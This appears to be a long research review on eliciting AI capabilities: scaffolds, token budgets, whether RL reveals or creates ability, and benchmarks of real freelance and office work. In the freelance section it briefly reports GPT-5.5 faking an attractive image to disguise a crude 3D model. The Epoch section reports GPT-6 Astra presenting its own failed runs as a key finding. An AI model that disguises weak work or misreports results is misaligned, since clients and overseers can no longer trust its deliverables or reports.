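Scaffolds can still make a large difference to newer models. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026), which uses "harness" to mean scaffold, cites results from HAL, a public comparison of AI agents. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in SWE-Agent, a scaffold made for software work, and 34% in a general-purpose one. GPT-5 on its medium thinking setting scored 46% and 12% respectively. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) tested five models with three scaffolds on GAIA, a benchmark of questions for AI assistants, and found that the same model's scores differed by up to 28 points between scaffolds, according to *Mingbird* (2026).

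These gaps show how far a badly chosen scaffold can lower a model's score. Moving Claude Sonnet 4.5 from the general-purpose scaffold to SWE-Agent doubles its score, but that only catches up with existing practice. A forecaster needs to know how much the best possible scaffold would improve on a good ordinary one.

METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) comes closer to testing this. METR ran Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex, commercial scaffolds that Anthropic and OpenAI have tuned for their own models. It compared the resulting time horizons with those from its usual, plainer scaffolds to see whether the plainer ones were lowering the models' measured performance. METR normally uses ReAct, a loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again, and Triframe, in which copies of the model propose and rate several actions before each step.

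The commercial scaffolds did no better. When METR repeatedly resampled the results to estimate the uncertainty, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, and neither difference was significant. Both products normally have a user who checks in on the work, but METR's tasks had none. GPT-5 sometimes ended its run in Codex by offering to do more, though no user was there to reply. In one Claude Code run, Opus 4.5 completed a four-step plan before identifying its solution as poor, then submitted it anyway. Claude Code may well help more when a user can object to the plan.

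Older results suggest that scaffolds used to matter more. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, collects scores on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored from 33.6% to 53.6% depending on the scaffold, whereas Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 scored from 73.2% to 77.6%. The second range combines two models, and there is less room to improve near the top of a benchmark. Still, the newer models scored about 20 points higher in their worst scaffold than the older one did in its best. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), DeepSeek's report on its own model, also found that performance held up when the scaffold changed. Developers probably now train into the model much of what scaffolds used to supply.

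Small comparisons can mislead. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 in four scaffolds on 15 simulated customer-service tasks, and the model's score ranged from 53% to 73%. That is a difference of three tasks, and chance alone could move a score by about two. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) found that a new scaffold can also change which tasks a model solves without raising its overall score. The model may therefore have some hidden ability, because picking the right scaffold for each task would beat using any single one, but someone would have to work out how to pick.

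AI can now do some of the work of improving scaffolds. In *Meta-Harness* (2026), a coding agent read the code, logs and scores of earlier scaffolds and wrote new ones. One of its scaffolds raised accuracy on 200 olympiad-level maths problems by an average of 4.7 points across five models not used in the search. *HarnessOpt-Bench* (2026) found that newer models are generally better at this kind of work. Drawing out ability may therefore become easier as models improve, but a gain of 4.7 points is modest compared with the difference between successive model generations.

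### More thinking time

Extra thinking time has produced some larger gains, mostly on tasks where earlier tests had set tight limits. McFadyen and colleagues compared scores at the usual token allowance for each benchmark with scores at a much larger one, averaged over six models:

| Benchmark | Usual allowance, in tokens | Larger allowance, in tokens | Average gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
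| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains on the first two benchmarks varied a lot between models, and the FrontierMath test used only 12 problems. Extra tokens could add less on the software benchmarks because the usual token allowances were already large, although TerminalBench scores were still rising at 10 million tokens. On HealthBench, 600 times more tokens made almost no difference.

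Repeated submissions account for some of the improvement. On Humanity's Last Exam, they added 25.2 points with feedback on whether each answer was right and 9.3 points without it. Even without that feedback, a run counted as a success if any of its answers was correct. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last answer, scores fell on most benchmarks. On HealthBench, models often found a good answer and then made it worse. These scores therefore overstate how much the extra tokens would help a user who can't tell which answer is right.

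The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), where McFadyen works, found a larger effect in cybersecurity. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports the length of task that a model can complete 80% of the time. For the best models, raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million increased this length from about 2 hours to 14. Newer models gained more than older ones, so the upward trend over the past year was about 60% steeper at the higher limit. The choice of token limit therefore affects the trend that a forecaster extends.

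Much of this gain comes from giving agents enough tokens to finish long tasks. AISI found that the tokens an agent needs rise roughly in line with the time a skilled person needs. One simulated attack on a computer network would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model finished it with fewer than 30 million tokens. An agent stopped at 2.5 million tokens would fail this task even if it could finish with more. A larger allowance reveals that ability, but it doesn't mean the model has begun to reason better.

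Raising the token limit helps much less when the limit isn't what holds an agent back. METR raised Opus 4.5's token limit in Claude Code from 8 million to 32 million, and the model's time horizon barely changed. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) tested three models on 642 software tasks and found that the typical failed run produced 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens as the typical successful one. The failing agents had kept going with something that didn't work instead of giving up early. Runs in which the agent tested its code after the last change had roughly twice the odds of success, so checking may help more than a longer run.

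Other benchmarks probably still give AI too little time. *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*, a post by joelbkr and a colleague at METR, points to WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. A person would need a few hours for each problem, which would cost hundreds of dollars, while the AI agents spend a few dollars at most. In PostTrainBench, agents have ten hours to improve a small language model, but several stop after two to four, even though longer runs tend to score higher. The two METR researchers had expected progress on RE-Bench, a set of open-ended AI research tasks, to level off as agents made more attempts, but it continued. However, this result comes from keeping the best of many attempts, which is easy on RE-Bench because the agent can see its score as it works, and progress within a single long attempt did level off.

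Returns to extra thinking generally diminish. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* finds this pattern across several benchmarks and argues that training compute still limits what a model can do overall. A commenter on joelbkr's post expects logarithmic returns at best from picking the best of many attempts, so each tenfold increase in spending would add no more than the one before. The two METR researchers say only that the limits are unclear, including which kinds of task extra tokens fail to help.

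### Thirty times more thinking

AI models might be able to do far more thinking on each task than they do today and still cost less than human workers. In 2026 Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on AI safety, compared the cost of AI and human work on METR's tasks. For each model, it took the tasks that the model had completed near its 50% time horizon and divided the cost of the tokens by the cost of paying a skilled person to do the same work. Wiblin reports in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* that the AI cost about 3% as much as the person, and that this share had not risen as models took on longer tasks.

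The finding bears on Ord's argument in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* that most recent progress came from models using more compute for each answer. If that meant paying more and more for the same work, AI could end up costing more than the people it was supposed to replace. Wiblin had made a similar argument in January 2026 but partly withdrew it after seeing Redwood's analysis. Models write far longer chains of thought than they did several years ago, mainly because people give them bigger tasks, which would also take a person longer.

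An earlier estimate suggested that the hourly cost of the best agents was rising quickly. It divided the budget a model needed to reach its full time horizon by the length of that horizon. This makes the hourly cost too high, because success on a few much longer tasks pushes up the budget. GPT-5 typically spent $1.29 on the one- to two-hour tasks that it completed, but under the older method it needed a budget of more than $10 to reach a time horizon in that range. Redwood's figure is probably too low, because it leaves out failed runs and models tend to succeed on the cheaper tasks. The trend looks more reliable than the 3% figure, since time horizons still doubled about every three months when Redwood capped spending at one thirty-second of the human cost.

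If AI does a task for 3% of what a person costs, a company could spend about 33 times as much on the AI before the two costs were equal. Wiblin describes this as a one-off opportunity. Performance would jump and then improve at the same rate as before, and AI would no longer be cheaper than human staff. That might still be a good deal for an AI company replacing its best-paid researchers.

The jump may not be large. Wiblin cites METR's rule of thumb for tasks on which a model has a 50% chance: it always completes about a third of them, sometimes completes another third and never completes the rest. If a company spent the extra money on repeated attempts, it could at best complete all of the middle third, which would raise the success rate from 50% to about 67%, and it would need a reliable way to recognise a correct result. One long attempt might do better if the model used the time to find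 its own mistakes, but the test that gave Opus 4.5 four times more tokens gives little reason to expect that.

Developers could draw more from finished models as thinking gets cheaper. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that much recent progress on benchmarks required more expensive models, but that the price of reaching any given score fell very quickly. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* gives this rapid fall as its reason for doubting that high thinking costs will last. Developers lower the price partly by training smaller models on the reasoning of larger ones. Cheaper tokens would make more attempts affordable, but they would not help with tasks that a model never completes.

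### How much is left

Gabriel Alfour, of the AI company Conjecture, thinks people consistently underestimate what existing models could do. People discovered most of GPT-3's known abilities after its release, by experimenting with prompts, tools and further training. Alfour argues that companies are now so busy building the next model that they never properly explore the current one. Safety rules that apply once a model reaches a certain ability might therefore take effect too late, because the model could have had that ability long before anyone noticed.

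Sceptics asked Alfour for a useful task that current models fail at but could do with better elicitation. Alfour replied that nobody should expect to have an example yet, since people know much more about using models now than they did three years ago and will know more in another three. The point about the past is fair, but the reply makes the claim of hidden ability hard to test, because someone could use the same reply to excuse any failure to find it.

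When GPT-5 was new, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research wrote that the gap had probably shrunk or stayed about the same since GPT-4. Reinforcement learning should already draw out most of what a model can do on the kinds of tasks it was trained on, at least with the amount of thinking allowed in training. Greenblatt guessed that spending at least as much as a human's wages on thinking might be worth 6 to 12 months of progress, but the cost would make this somewhat impractical.

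Greenblatt accepts that models may have more untapped ability on messy tasks, where success is hard to check. As a cautious upper limit, he suggests assuming that with better elicitation they could do as well on messy tasks as they already do on the tasks they train on. This limit helps guard against surprise, but it isn't an estimate of how much of the gap better elicitation would close.

A good way to settle the disagreement would be to test whether the best models of 6, 12 or 18 months ago could match today's with enough effort. SWE-bench scores allow a rough version of this test. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 49% in a version of SWE-agent with added tools, and that Opus 4 scored 73.2% in the same scaffold. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* cites a score of 62.2% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet with strong elicitation. If the figures are comparable,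 better elicitation closed a little over half the gap between the two models. Alfour is right that the older model could do more than its ordinary score suggested, but it still did not match Opus 4.

For software, the newer evidence favours Greenblatt, because the commercial scaffolds and the larger token allowance added almost nothing to Opus 4.5 in METR's tests. AISI's cybersecurity result looks better for Alfour, since a sevenfold increase in task length would take about 13 months at the rate of progress AISI had measured earlier. But that increase is measured from an allowance of only 2.5 million tokens, which was too low for long tasks. Nobody has run comparable experiments on messy work, which matters most for AGI, so the disagreement there remains open.

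Scores from some prompting methods also overstate what a model can do alone, because a person has to write detailed instructions for each new task and so does part of the work. If a model can manage a project only after an expert has broken it into 40 steps, the result shows that it can do the steps but not that it could replace the expert.

### Why companies leave old models behind

Companies have little reason to keep improving an old model, because they usually gain more by putting the same staff and chips into the next one. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, GPT-5.2 in December and GPT-5.4 the following March, according to the list of models that McFadyen and colleagues tested. A team that spent six months on better prompts and tools for GPT-5 might have ended up with something worse than the new model with ordinary prompts and tools. Developers' goals also change. In 2023 and 2024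 they mostly wanted better chatbots, and by 2025 they wanted coding agents.

The last AI models that researchers explored thoroughly were probably BERT, a language model from 2018, and ResNet-50, an image-recognition model from 2015. Thousands of people spent years finding new uses for them. No recent flagship model has had that kind of attention, so the lack of dramatic discoveries about old models is only weak evidence that nothing is left to discover.

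This makes it hard to put a firm upper limit on what current models could do. For example, no experiment has ruled out that a strong team with four years and a tenth of the original training compute could get today's best models to automate 95% of current AI research tasks. Most people who worry about AI risk would probably doubt this, including many who expect AGI soon. Even if it were true, it would hardly bring AGI forward, because developers would release many stronger models during those four years. This latent capability would matter much more if developers stopped training new models.

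## Experiments on whether reinforcement learning reveals or creates ability

Better prompts, scaffolds and token allowances can only bring out abilities a finished model already has, but RL might also create new ones. If RL only makes a model reliable at things its base model could already do occasionally, pre-training sets a ceiling, and a developer who keeps adding RL to the same base model will eventually reach it. Forecasts then depend on whether today's base models already contain enough ability for AGI and, if not, how fast pre-training is improving. If RL creates abilities that were not latent in the base model, the growth of RL itself matters more, including how much compute developers spend on it and how many good training tasks they can make. Douglas's expectation that models will be able to automate any white-collar job can be right only if the ceiling is absent or very high.

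### Counting many attempts

Researchers usually study this by giving a model many attempts at the same problem. They measure pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. If a model succeeds with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model solves a problem on 5% of attempts, its chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts (its pass@64) is 1 − 0.95⁶⁴, or about 96%. On a test that allows one attempt, the model would usually look incapable. If RL then raised its success rate to 90%, the training could fairly be said to have revealed the ability.

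Nobody knows p in advance. Researchers therefore collect n attempts, where n is at least k, count the c correct ones and calculate

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n, so the fraction is the share of groups of k attempts that contain no right answer. With four attempts and one right answer, three of the six possible pairs miss the right answer, so pass@2 is 50%. Putting the observed success rate of 25% into the simpler formula would give 44%, and this method underestimates pass@k on average.

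A benchmark's pass@k is the average over its problems, and it can fall while the model becomes more useful. If a base model solves each of ten problems 5% of the time, its pass@1 is 5% and its pass@64 is 96%. If RL then raises the success rate to 90% on eight of them and lowers it to zero on the other two, pass@1 rises to 72% but pass@64 falls to 80%.

Lucky guesses can inflate the figure. Answers in the AIME, an American mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that picked one at random would have a pass@256 of 23% and a pass@1,024 of 64%. Programming problems are less vulnerable to this because code is very unlikely to pass a whole set of tests by accident.

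### Base models catch up

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared how models performed on mathematics, programming and problems with images before and after RL. The mathematics experiments started from pure base models, mainly Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion weights, along with a Llama model with 8 billion. Each model got the same prompts before and after RL, without worked examples, and up to 1,024 attempts per problem.

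The RL-trained models did better on a single attempt, two of them by nearly 30%, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of university-level science and maths problems, the largest base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. On the 2024 AIME, the 7-billion-weight base model solved 23 of 30 problems at least once, and its RL-trained version solved 19 of those 23. In a batch of programming problems, the RL-trained model solved 20, all but one of which the base model also solved.

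Longer training widened the split. Yue and colleagues followed Qwen2.5-7B through one RL run and tested it on maths problems held back from training:

| Stage of training | Solved on one attempt | Solved within 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 steps of RL | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 steps | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 steps | 28.3% | 63.9% |

To check for lucky guesses, the team read the reasoning behind rare correct answers. Among the hardest GSM8K problems that the base model solved, 24 of 25 had at least one valid line of reasoning. After removing AIME questions that were easy to guess, the team found the same for five of six clear cases. The AIME sample is tiny, but the programming results are consistent with it, so guessing probably doesn't explain the main finding.

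Yue and colleagues concluded that the base model limits what current RL methods can achieve. They also made the stronger claim that the base model could already produce all the reasoning used by the RL-trained model. Part of their evidence was the probability the base model assigned to the RL-trained model's answers, which they measured on only two AIME problems. They left open whether much more RL would change their conclusion, and suggested that better exploration or training over many steps of interaction might.

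Even if the base model's ability does set a ceiling on what RL can achieve, that ceiling was far above the scores RL reached. The base model solved 69% of the held-out problems within 256 attempts, while none of the six RL algorithms tested raised its single-attempt score above 29%. Some of that gap probably reflects lucky guesses, but the rest is, fairly literally, latent ability that RL had not brought out. The ceiling argument therefore doesn't rule out large gains from the base models that developers already have.

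Distillation, which trains a model on reasoning written by a stronger one, raised scores whether the model was allowed few attempts or many. But it requires a stronger model, so it helps less in explaining how the best models improve.

The crossover also appears in newer models. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that RL raised the single-attempt score of Qwen3-14B by 2.1 points and lowered its pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tested Qwen3-4B on 120 AIME problems. RL nearly doubled its single-attempt score, from 10.3% to 19.8%, but at 256 attempts the model had solved about 61% of the problems both with and without RL. Lucky guesses may account for part of both totals.

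Zhang and colleagues also looked at what the training had changed. They let the base model write its own answers but substituted the RL-trained model's preferred token wherever the two models' top choices differed, which was about 4% of the time. This recovered 90.5% of the gain. Making the base model start with the word "Alright", as the RL-trained model did, recovered 35% of the gain alone. But inserting "Wait" by a fixed rule, to imitate the RL-trained model's habit of stopping to check, lowered accuracy from 10% to below 5%. RL seems to have taught the model which choice to make at particular moments, which a general instruction to reflect more does not replace.

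The mixture of the two models solved 67.5% of the problems within 256 attempts, significantly more than the RL-trained model did alone. RL had therefore taught the trained model something useful that its own pass@256 didn't reflect, perhaps because its answers had become less varied. Zhang and colleagues point out that a finite number of attempts can't reveal everything a model can produce.

### Problems that RL fixed

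Another approach is to take problems that a model got wrong before RL and right afterwards, and test whether the original model can solve them if given more attempts. Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, found 29 such GSM8K problems for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and gave the original model 64 attempts at each. It solved 60% of them within four attempts, 91% within 16 and all 29 within 64. Its average success rate was 23.5% per attempt, much too high for luck, so the model could already solve these problems sometimes before RL.

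In a related model, much of the early gain came from better formatting. The training rewarded an answer only if it was correct and in the required format. Before RL, 5% of the model's answers met both conditions, while 27.5% were correct regardless of format. A short run of RL raised the first figure to 17.5% but the second only to 30.8%, an increase small enough to be due to chance. A benchmark that required the format would have made the model's mathematical ability appear to more than triple.

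Longer training did improve the reasoning. After another 2,000 steps, accuracy regardless of format rose from 30.0% to 40.8%, which Du and colleagues call a modest but genuine gain. But this is accuracy on single attempts, so it doesn't show that the model couldn't have found the additional correct answers before, given more tries.

They also compared RL with putting a few worked examples in the prompt. On GSM8K, the examples raised the base model's score from 39.6% to 74.8%, almost level with the 76.0% it reached through RL. On MATH-500, a harder set, the examples raised its score from 36.0% to 45.2%, while RL raised it to 61.4%. Prompting thus gave nearly all of RL's benefit on school-level problems but only about a third of it on harder ones.

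### From no successes to complete mastery

The best evidence that RL can create an ability comes from puzzles that could not have been in any model's training text. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, based them on Manufactoria, a 2010 browser game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. They wrote new puzzles and invented a programming language for the solutions. In one family of puzzles, the program has to accept a robot only if its tape contains a certain sequence of colours. Qwen3-4B solved none of the 100 test puzzles in 128 attempts at each.

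Ordinary RL failed as well, because the usual algorithm learns nothing from a problem when every attempt fails. The model makes a group of attempts at each problem, and the algorithm reinforces those that score above the group's average. If they all fail, none is above average, so there is nothing to reinforce. Even with a success rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 1.6% of groups of 16 attempts would contain a success. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that the problems that most require new reasoning therefore provide no reward to learn from.

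Sun and colleagues got around this by first rewarding each program for the share of test cases it passed. This helped for about 100 steps, but progress then levelled off with fewer than 1% of programs passing every test. They then rewarded only complete solutions. The success rate stayed below 1% for roughly 450 more steps before rising sharply, and the trained model solved all 100 test puzzles.

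Even with partial credit, the model still solved none of the puzzles in a harder family. Practice on easier puzzles could replace partial credit if they also involved matching patterns of colours, but not if they involved reading the colours as numbers. The team also trained the model to write programs that simulate bouncing balls. It learned to combine skills it had practised separately, such as handling gravity and a moving container. Its success rate on those combinations rose from almost zero to 60–70%, but stayed near zero on qualitatively new kinds of motion.

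After 12,800 failures, the base model's average success rate on the Manufactoria task could still be as high as about 0.02%. A defender of the ceiling argument could therefore reply that the solution was in the base model all along, at a success rate too low to notice. But Yue and colleagues acknowledge that with an astronomical number of attempts, even random tokens would eventually produce a correct answer. Calling an ability latent isn't useful if finding it would take millions of attempts. The ceiling argument therefore needs a limit on the number of attempts, and Sun and colleagues showed that RL can exceed the ceiling under any practical limit.

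### Combining simple skills

Small improvements can also add up to what looks like a new ability. In *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) invented four kinds of algebra, including one based on the turns of a Rubik's cube. They trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma models only on single operations, then tested them on problems that required two to five. Before training, the models had failed some of these problems on all 128 attempts. After 100 steps of RL, they solved 22.6% of those problems at least one time in eight, and their success rate on the ones they solved averaged about 60%.

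The explanation is that the success rates on individual steps multiply. If a problem has five steps and a model gets each one right 30% of the time, it will solve the whole problem 0.24% of the time (0.3⁵). Raising the rate on each step to 70% raises the rate on the whole problem to 16.8% (0.7⁵), which is about 70 times as high. In the experiments, success on whole problems closely followed the product of the success rates on the steps.

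Wang and colleagues count the result as a new capability, but that classification depends on how many attempts they counted. A model with a 0.24% success rate has a 27% chance of solving the problem within 128 attempts and a 99% chance within 2,000. It would be equally accurate to say that RL improved existing skills until they were good enough to use together.

For a forecaster, RL's practical effect matters more than whether it reveals or creates ability. Even if RL only makes models more reliable at what they can already do, it could greatly lengthen the tasks AI can complete. Suppose a job has 100 steps and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish 37% of such jobs, while one that gets each step right 99.9% of the time will finish 90%. These figures are only an illustration, because real agents can notice and repair some mistakes.

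The training also made Llama and Gemma noticeably worse at some single operations they had already mastered. RL maximises the average reward, so a large gain on common problems can outweigh the loss of a rarer skill.

### Why the results differ

*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) offers the most convincing way to fit these findings together. What RL can do depends on whether the model sometimes produces a complete solution and whether it can carry out each part of one. If it can do both, RL makes complete solutions more frequent. If it can carry out the parts but never combines them, RL has to find a way to combine them and may get no reward. If it can't carry out some of the parts, it probably needs other training first.

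Qu tested this with two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end and the other adds 3 to the first digit, dropping any carry, so applying them in turn to 48213 gives 82134 and then 12134. Three small models learned both operations almost perfectly but solved none of 150 test problems that combined them, even with 64 attempts each. Qu then gave some copies worked examples of combinations before starting RL. The table shows single-attempt success before and after RL:

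| Worked examples of combinations | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% → 0% | 0% → 47.6% | 0% → 0% |
| 100 | 6.4% → 45.2% | 54.8% → 97.9% | 4.6% → 31.1% |
| 300 | 75.1% → 98.8% | 96.0% → 98.9% | 19.2% → 86.8% |

Gemma's improvement from zero is probably not an exception. Qu checked the training problems and found that Gemma had solved 6 out of 2,000 at least once in 64 attempts before RL began, which was apparently enough to get it started. The other two models knew every part they needed but never produced a whole solution, so they learned nothing without examples.

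Differences in tasks and rewards account for much of the disagreement. Yue and colleagues mostly used school and competition mathematics, which pre-training text covers well. Their 7-billion-parameter base model solved 96% of the problems in one benchmark when given 256 attempts at each, so RL had almost no room to improve on it. Sun and colleagues chose puzzles that the base model could not solve and gave partial credit until the model could find complete solutions. Wang and colleagues rewarded single steps, at which the models already sometimes succeeded.

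The length of training matters mainly when there is something new to find. The Manufactoria run still looked like a failure 400 steps after the switch to full solutions, whereas 450 steps on familiar maths made Qwen2.5-7B more reliable and narrower. Training on very hard problems can do harm. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes a model that gave the right answer to a geometry question with no working at all, and training reinforced this shortcut by rewarding the answer. Models in that study learned more from easy and medium problems alone than from the full set.

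The effect of RL may also depend on the model's earlier training. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found that RL raised both pass@1 and pass@32 when applied directly to a partly pre-trained model. If the model had first been trained on correct solutions to the same questions, RL improved only its reliability. Earlier training can't be the whole explanation, because Yue and colleagues also applied RL directly to base models in their maths tests. But they allowed many more attempts, and a lead at 32 attempts can disappear by 256.

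### What small models can show about frontier systems

Nearly all of these experiments used models with 1 to 32 billion weights, and most trained them for a few hundred steps on short problems. Leading developers use larger base models and train them as agents that work through long tasks with tools. Yue and colleagues thought this kind of training was one of the changes that might overcome the limit.

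Experiments on small models do establish some general points. The Manufactoria result refutes the claim that RL can never enable a model to solve problems it couldn't already solve in a practical number of attempts. Yue and colleagues showed that higher scores after RL don't prove that a model has learned to solve new problems. A model of any size learns nothing from a run in which every attempt gets the same reward.

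Experiments on small models can't show the limit of a frontier base model's abilities, or how much of a frontier model's improvement came from exceeding that limit. They probably understate what RL can do at the frontier. A stronger base model occasionally succeeds at more tasks, which gives RL more to reinforce, and a rich developer can pay for far more attempts and hire experts to write tasks with partial credit. Outsiders can't easily check, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not release the base models behind their best systems.

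*Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) comes closer to current practice. It applied RL to Kimi K2.7 Code, a full-scale coding model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, using 1,700 expert-built tasks, then tested the model on six outside benchmarks. It concluded that the model already had most of the subject knowledge and that what carried over was "a way of finishing work". *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026) similarly found that, in agents with 8 billion weights, skills rarely used before RL mostly stayed rare, while the training changed how the agents chose and combined the skills they had.

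Both findings are consistent with the latent-capability argument, but neither study shows that the skills RL rearranged came from pre-training. Earlier post-training could have created them, because Kimi K2.7 Code was already a finished product when the experiment began, and the smaller agents had already been trained on worked examples.

The comparison also gets harder to run as tasks get longer. Giving a model 256 attempts at a maths problem takes little compute, but 256 attempts at a project that would take a person a week are equivalent to about five years of human work. The experiments also need a reliable way to grade each attempt, so they use mathematics, code and puzzles, and leave open whether RL can teach the judgement that messy tasks require.

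## What deployed systems do in real work

Messy work is harder to test than maths, code and puzzles, but some researchers have tested it by giving AI systems freelance projects, the daily tasks of a research organisation and a café to run. The best systems improved greatly during 2026, but they still do better when somebody else has worked out what needs doing.

### Office tasks with a clear brief

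The tidiest of these tests is GDPval, which OpenAI released in September 2025. Experienced professionals in 44 occupations, from estate agents to financial advisers, wrote tasks that people do at a computer, and graders compared each model's answer with a human's. Wiblin reports that the best models won about 40% of the comparisons at first. By July 2026, graders preferred the human's answer over one from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 less than 5% of the time.

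Humans graded the first answers and AI models graded the later ones, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable. Wiblin still thinks the models improved a lot, because less than a year earlier, AI graders also preferred the human answers. A more serious limitation is that every task comes with a clear scope. An analyst who has to notice that the sales figures are wrong and find out whom to ask has a harder job than one who is given the corrected figures and asked for a chart.

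### Freelance projects

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research group, and the data company Scale AI built a harder test from 240 real commissions, collected mostly from freelancers (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025, *Remote Labor Index*). The projects include floor plans, animated advertisements, games and data analyses. Each comes with the client's brief, the freelancer's starting files and the delivered work. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200. Three people compare the AI's version with the professional's, and the AI succeeds if most of them think a reasonable client would accept its version as at least equally good.

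In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, succeeded on six of the 240 projects (2.5%). Across all the agents, evaluators found poor quality in 46% of the deliverables, missing parts in 36% and corrupt or unusable files in 18%, with some deliverables having more than one of these faults. Videos that were far too short were a common problem, such as one that ran for eight seconds when the client had asked for eight minutes.

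By July 2026, Fable 5 had raised the best score to 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) gives 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The best agent's completion rate rose from one project in 40 to two in five in thirteen months.

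Some of the increase up to July probably came from better elicitation. The Center for AI Safety gave the newer models a full desktop with more than 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours per project and a second agent that criticised the work as a demanding client would. It compared new models in this set-up with old models in the old one, so the results don't show how much the set-up contributed. But the model clearly mattered too, because in the new set-up GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% and Fable 5 scored 15.8%. Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project, against $50 for the others, mainly because its tokens cost more.

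Agents tended to overrate their own work, but they improved it when another agent pointed out the faults. This is evidence of latent ability, because a model that can correct a drawing after such a review already had part of the skill and failed to use it.

But AI graders also miss a lot of flaws. The Center for AI Safety built an automatic judge and adjusted it until its verdicts on older models matched those of human evaluators. The judge then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, compared with 6.3% for humans, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.3% for humans. In one project, GPT-5.5 made a crude 3D model of a bathroom and used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of it. A judge can catch this only by opening the 3D file in the right program, and using such programs is among current agents' weakest skills. AI graders may have overrated new models on GDPval as well.

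Mazeika and colleagues also excluded jobs that require talking to a client, working in a team or waiting weeks to see a result, which removed much of what makes work messy. *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) argues that even high scores on such self-contained tasks would not mean that AI could automate whole digital professions.

Within these limits, the time a project would take a person did not predict whether AI could do it. Models finished in minutes some digital art and coding projects that would have taken a person hours, but they could not transcribe music or playtest a real-time game, which a skilled person can do quickly. Forecasters therefore can't assume that the time horizon METR measures on software tasks holds for freelance work in general.

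### Work inside an organisation

Employees also have to know how their organisation does things. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested this by giving six models 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). It judged the results by the standards it applies to its staff.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) found that the best two models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the task requirements on average. They did better on coding and data analysis than on tasks that called for judgement. Epoch would have rejected or sent back all of their work if an employee had submitted it. For example, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and gave them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key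 finding about what the models could do. Any competent researcher might set the token limit too low, but a good one would be suspicious of the result.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported in November that neither of these newer models met Epoch's standard for employees, although they led Epoch's general index of AI ability. However, Epoch removed a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt. Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work.

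Scores on longer assignments depend a lot on how strict the marking is. In AA-Briefcase, which came out around July 2026, models have to complete a month of work in fields such as product management, sorting through thousands of disorganised files and balancing the demands of different people. Wiblin reports that Fable 5 met every requirement of an assignment only about 3% of the time. A model could score that low while meeting most of the requirements. If an assignment had 30 independent requirements and a model met each one 90% of the time, it would meet all 30 only about 4% of the time (0.9³⁰).

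Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* shows a similar gap between partial and complete success on 122 long professional tasks. The leading model in autumn 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, scored 77.4% with partial credit but fully passed only 45.9% of the tasks. A grader can verify the outcomes, so a lack of checkable answers can't be the only reason models fail at long work.

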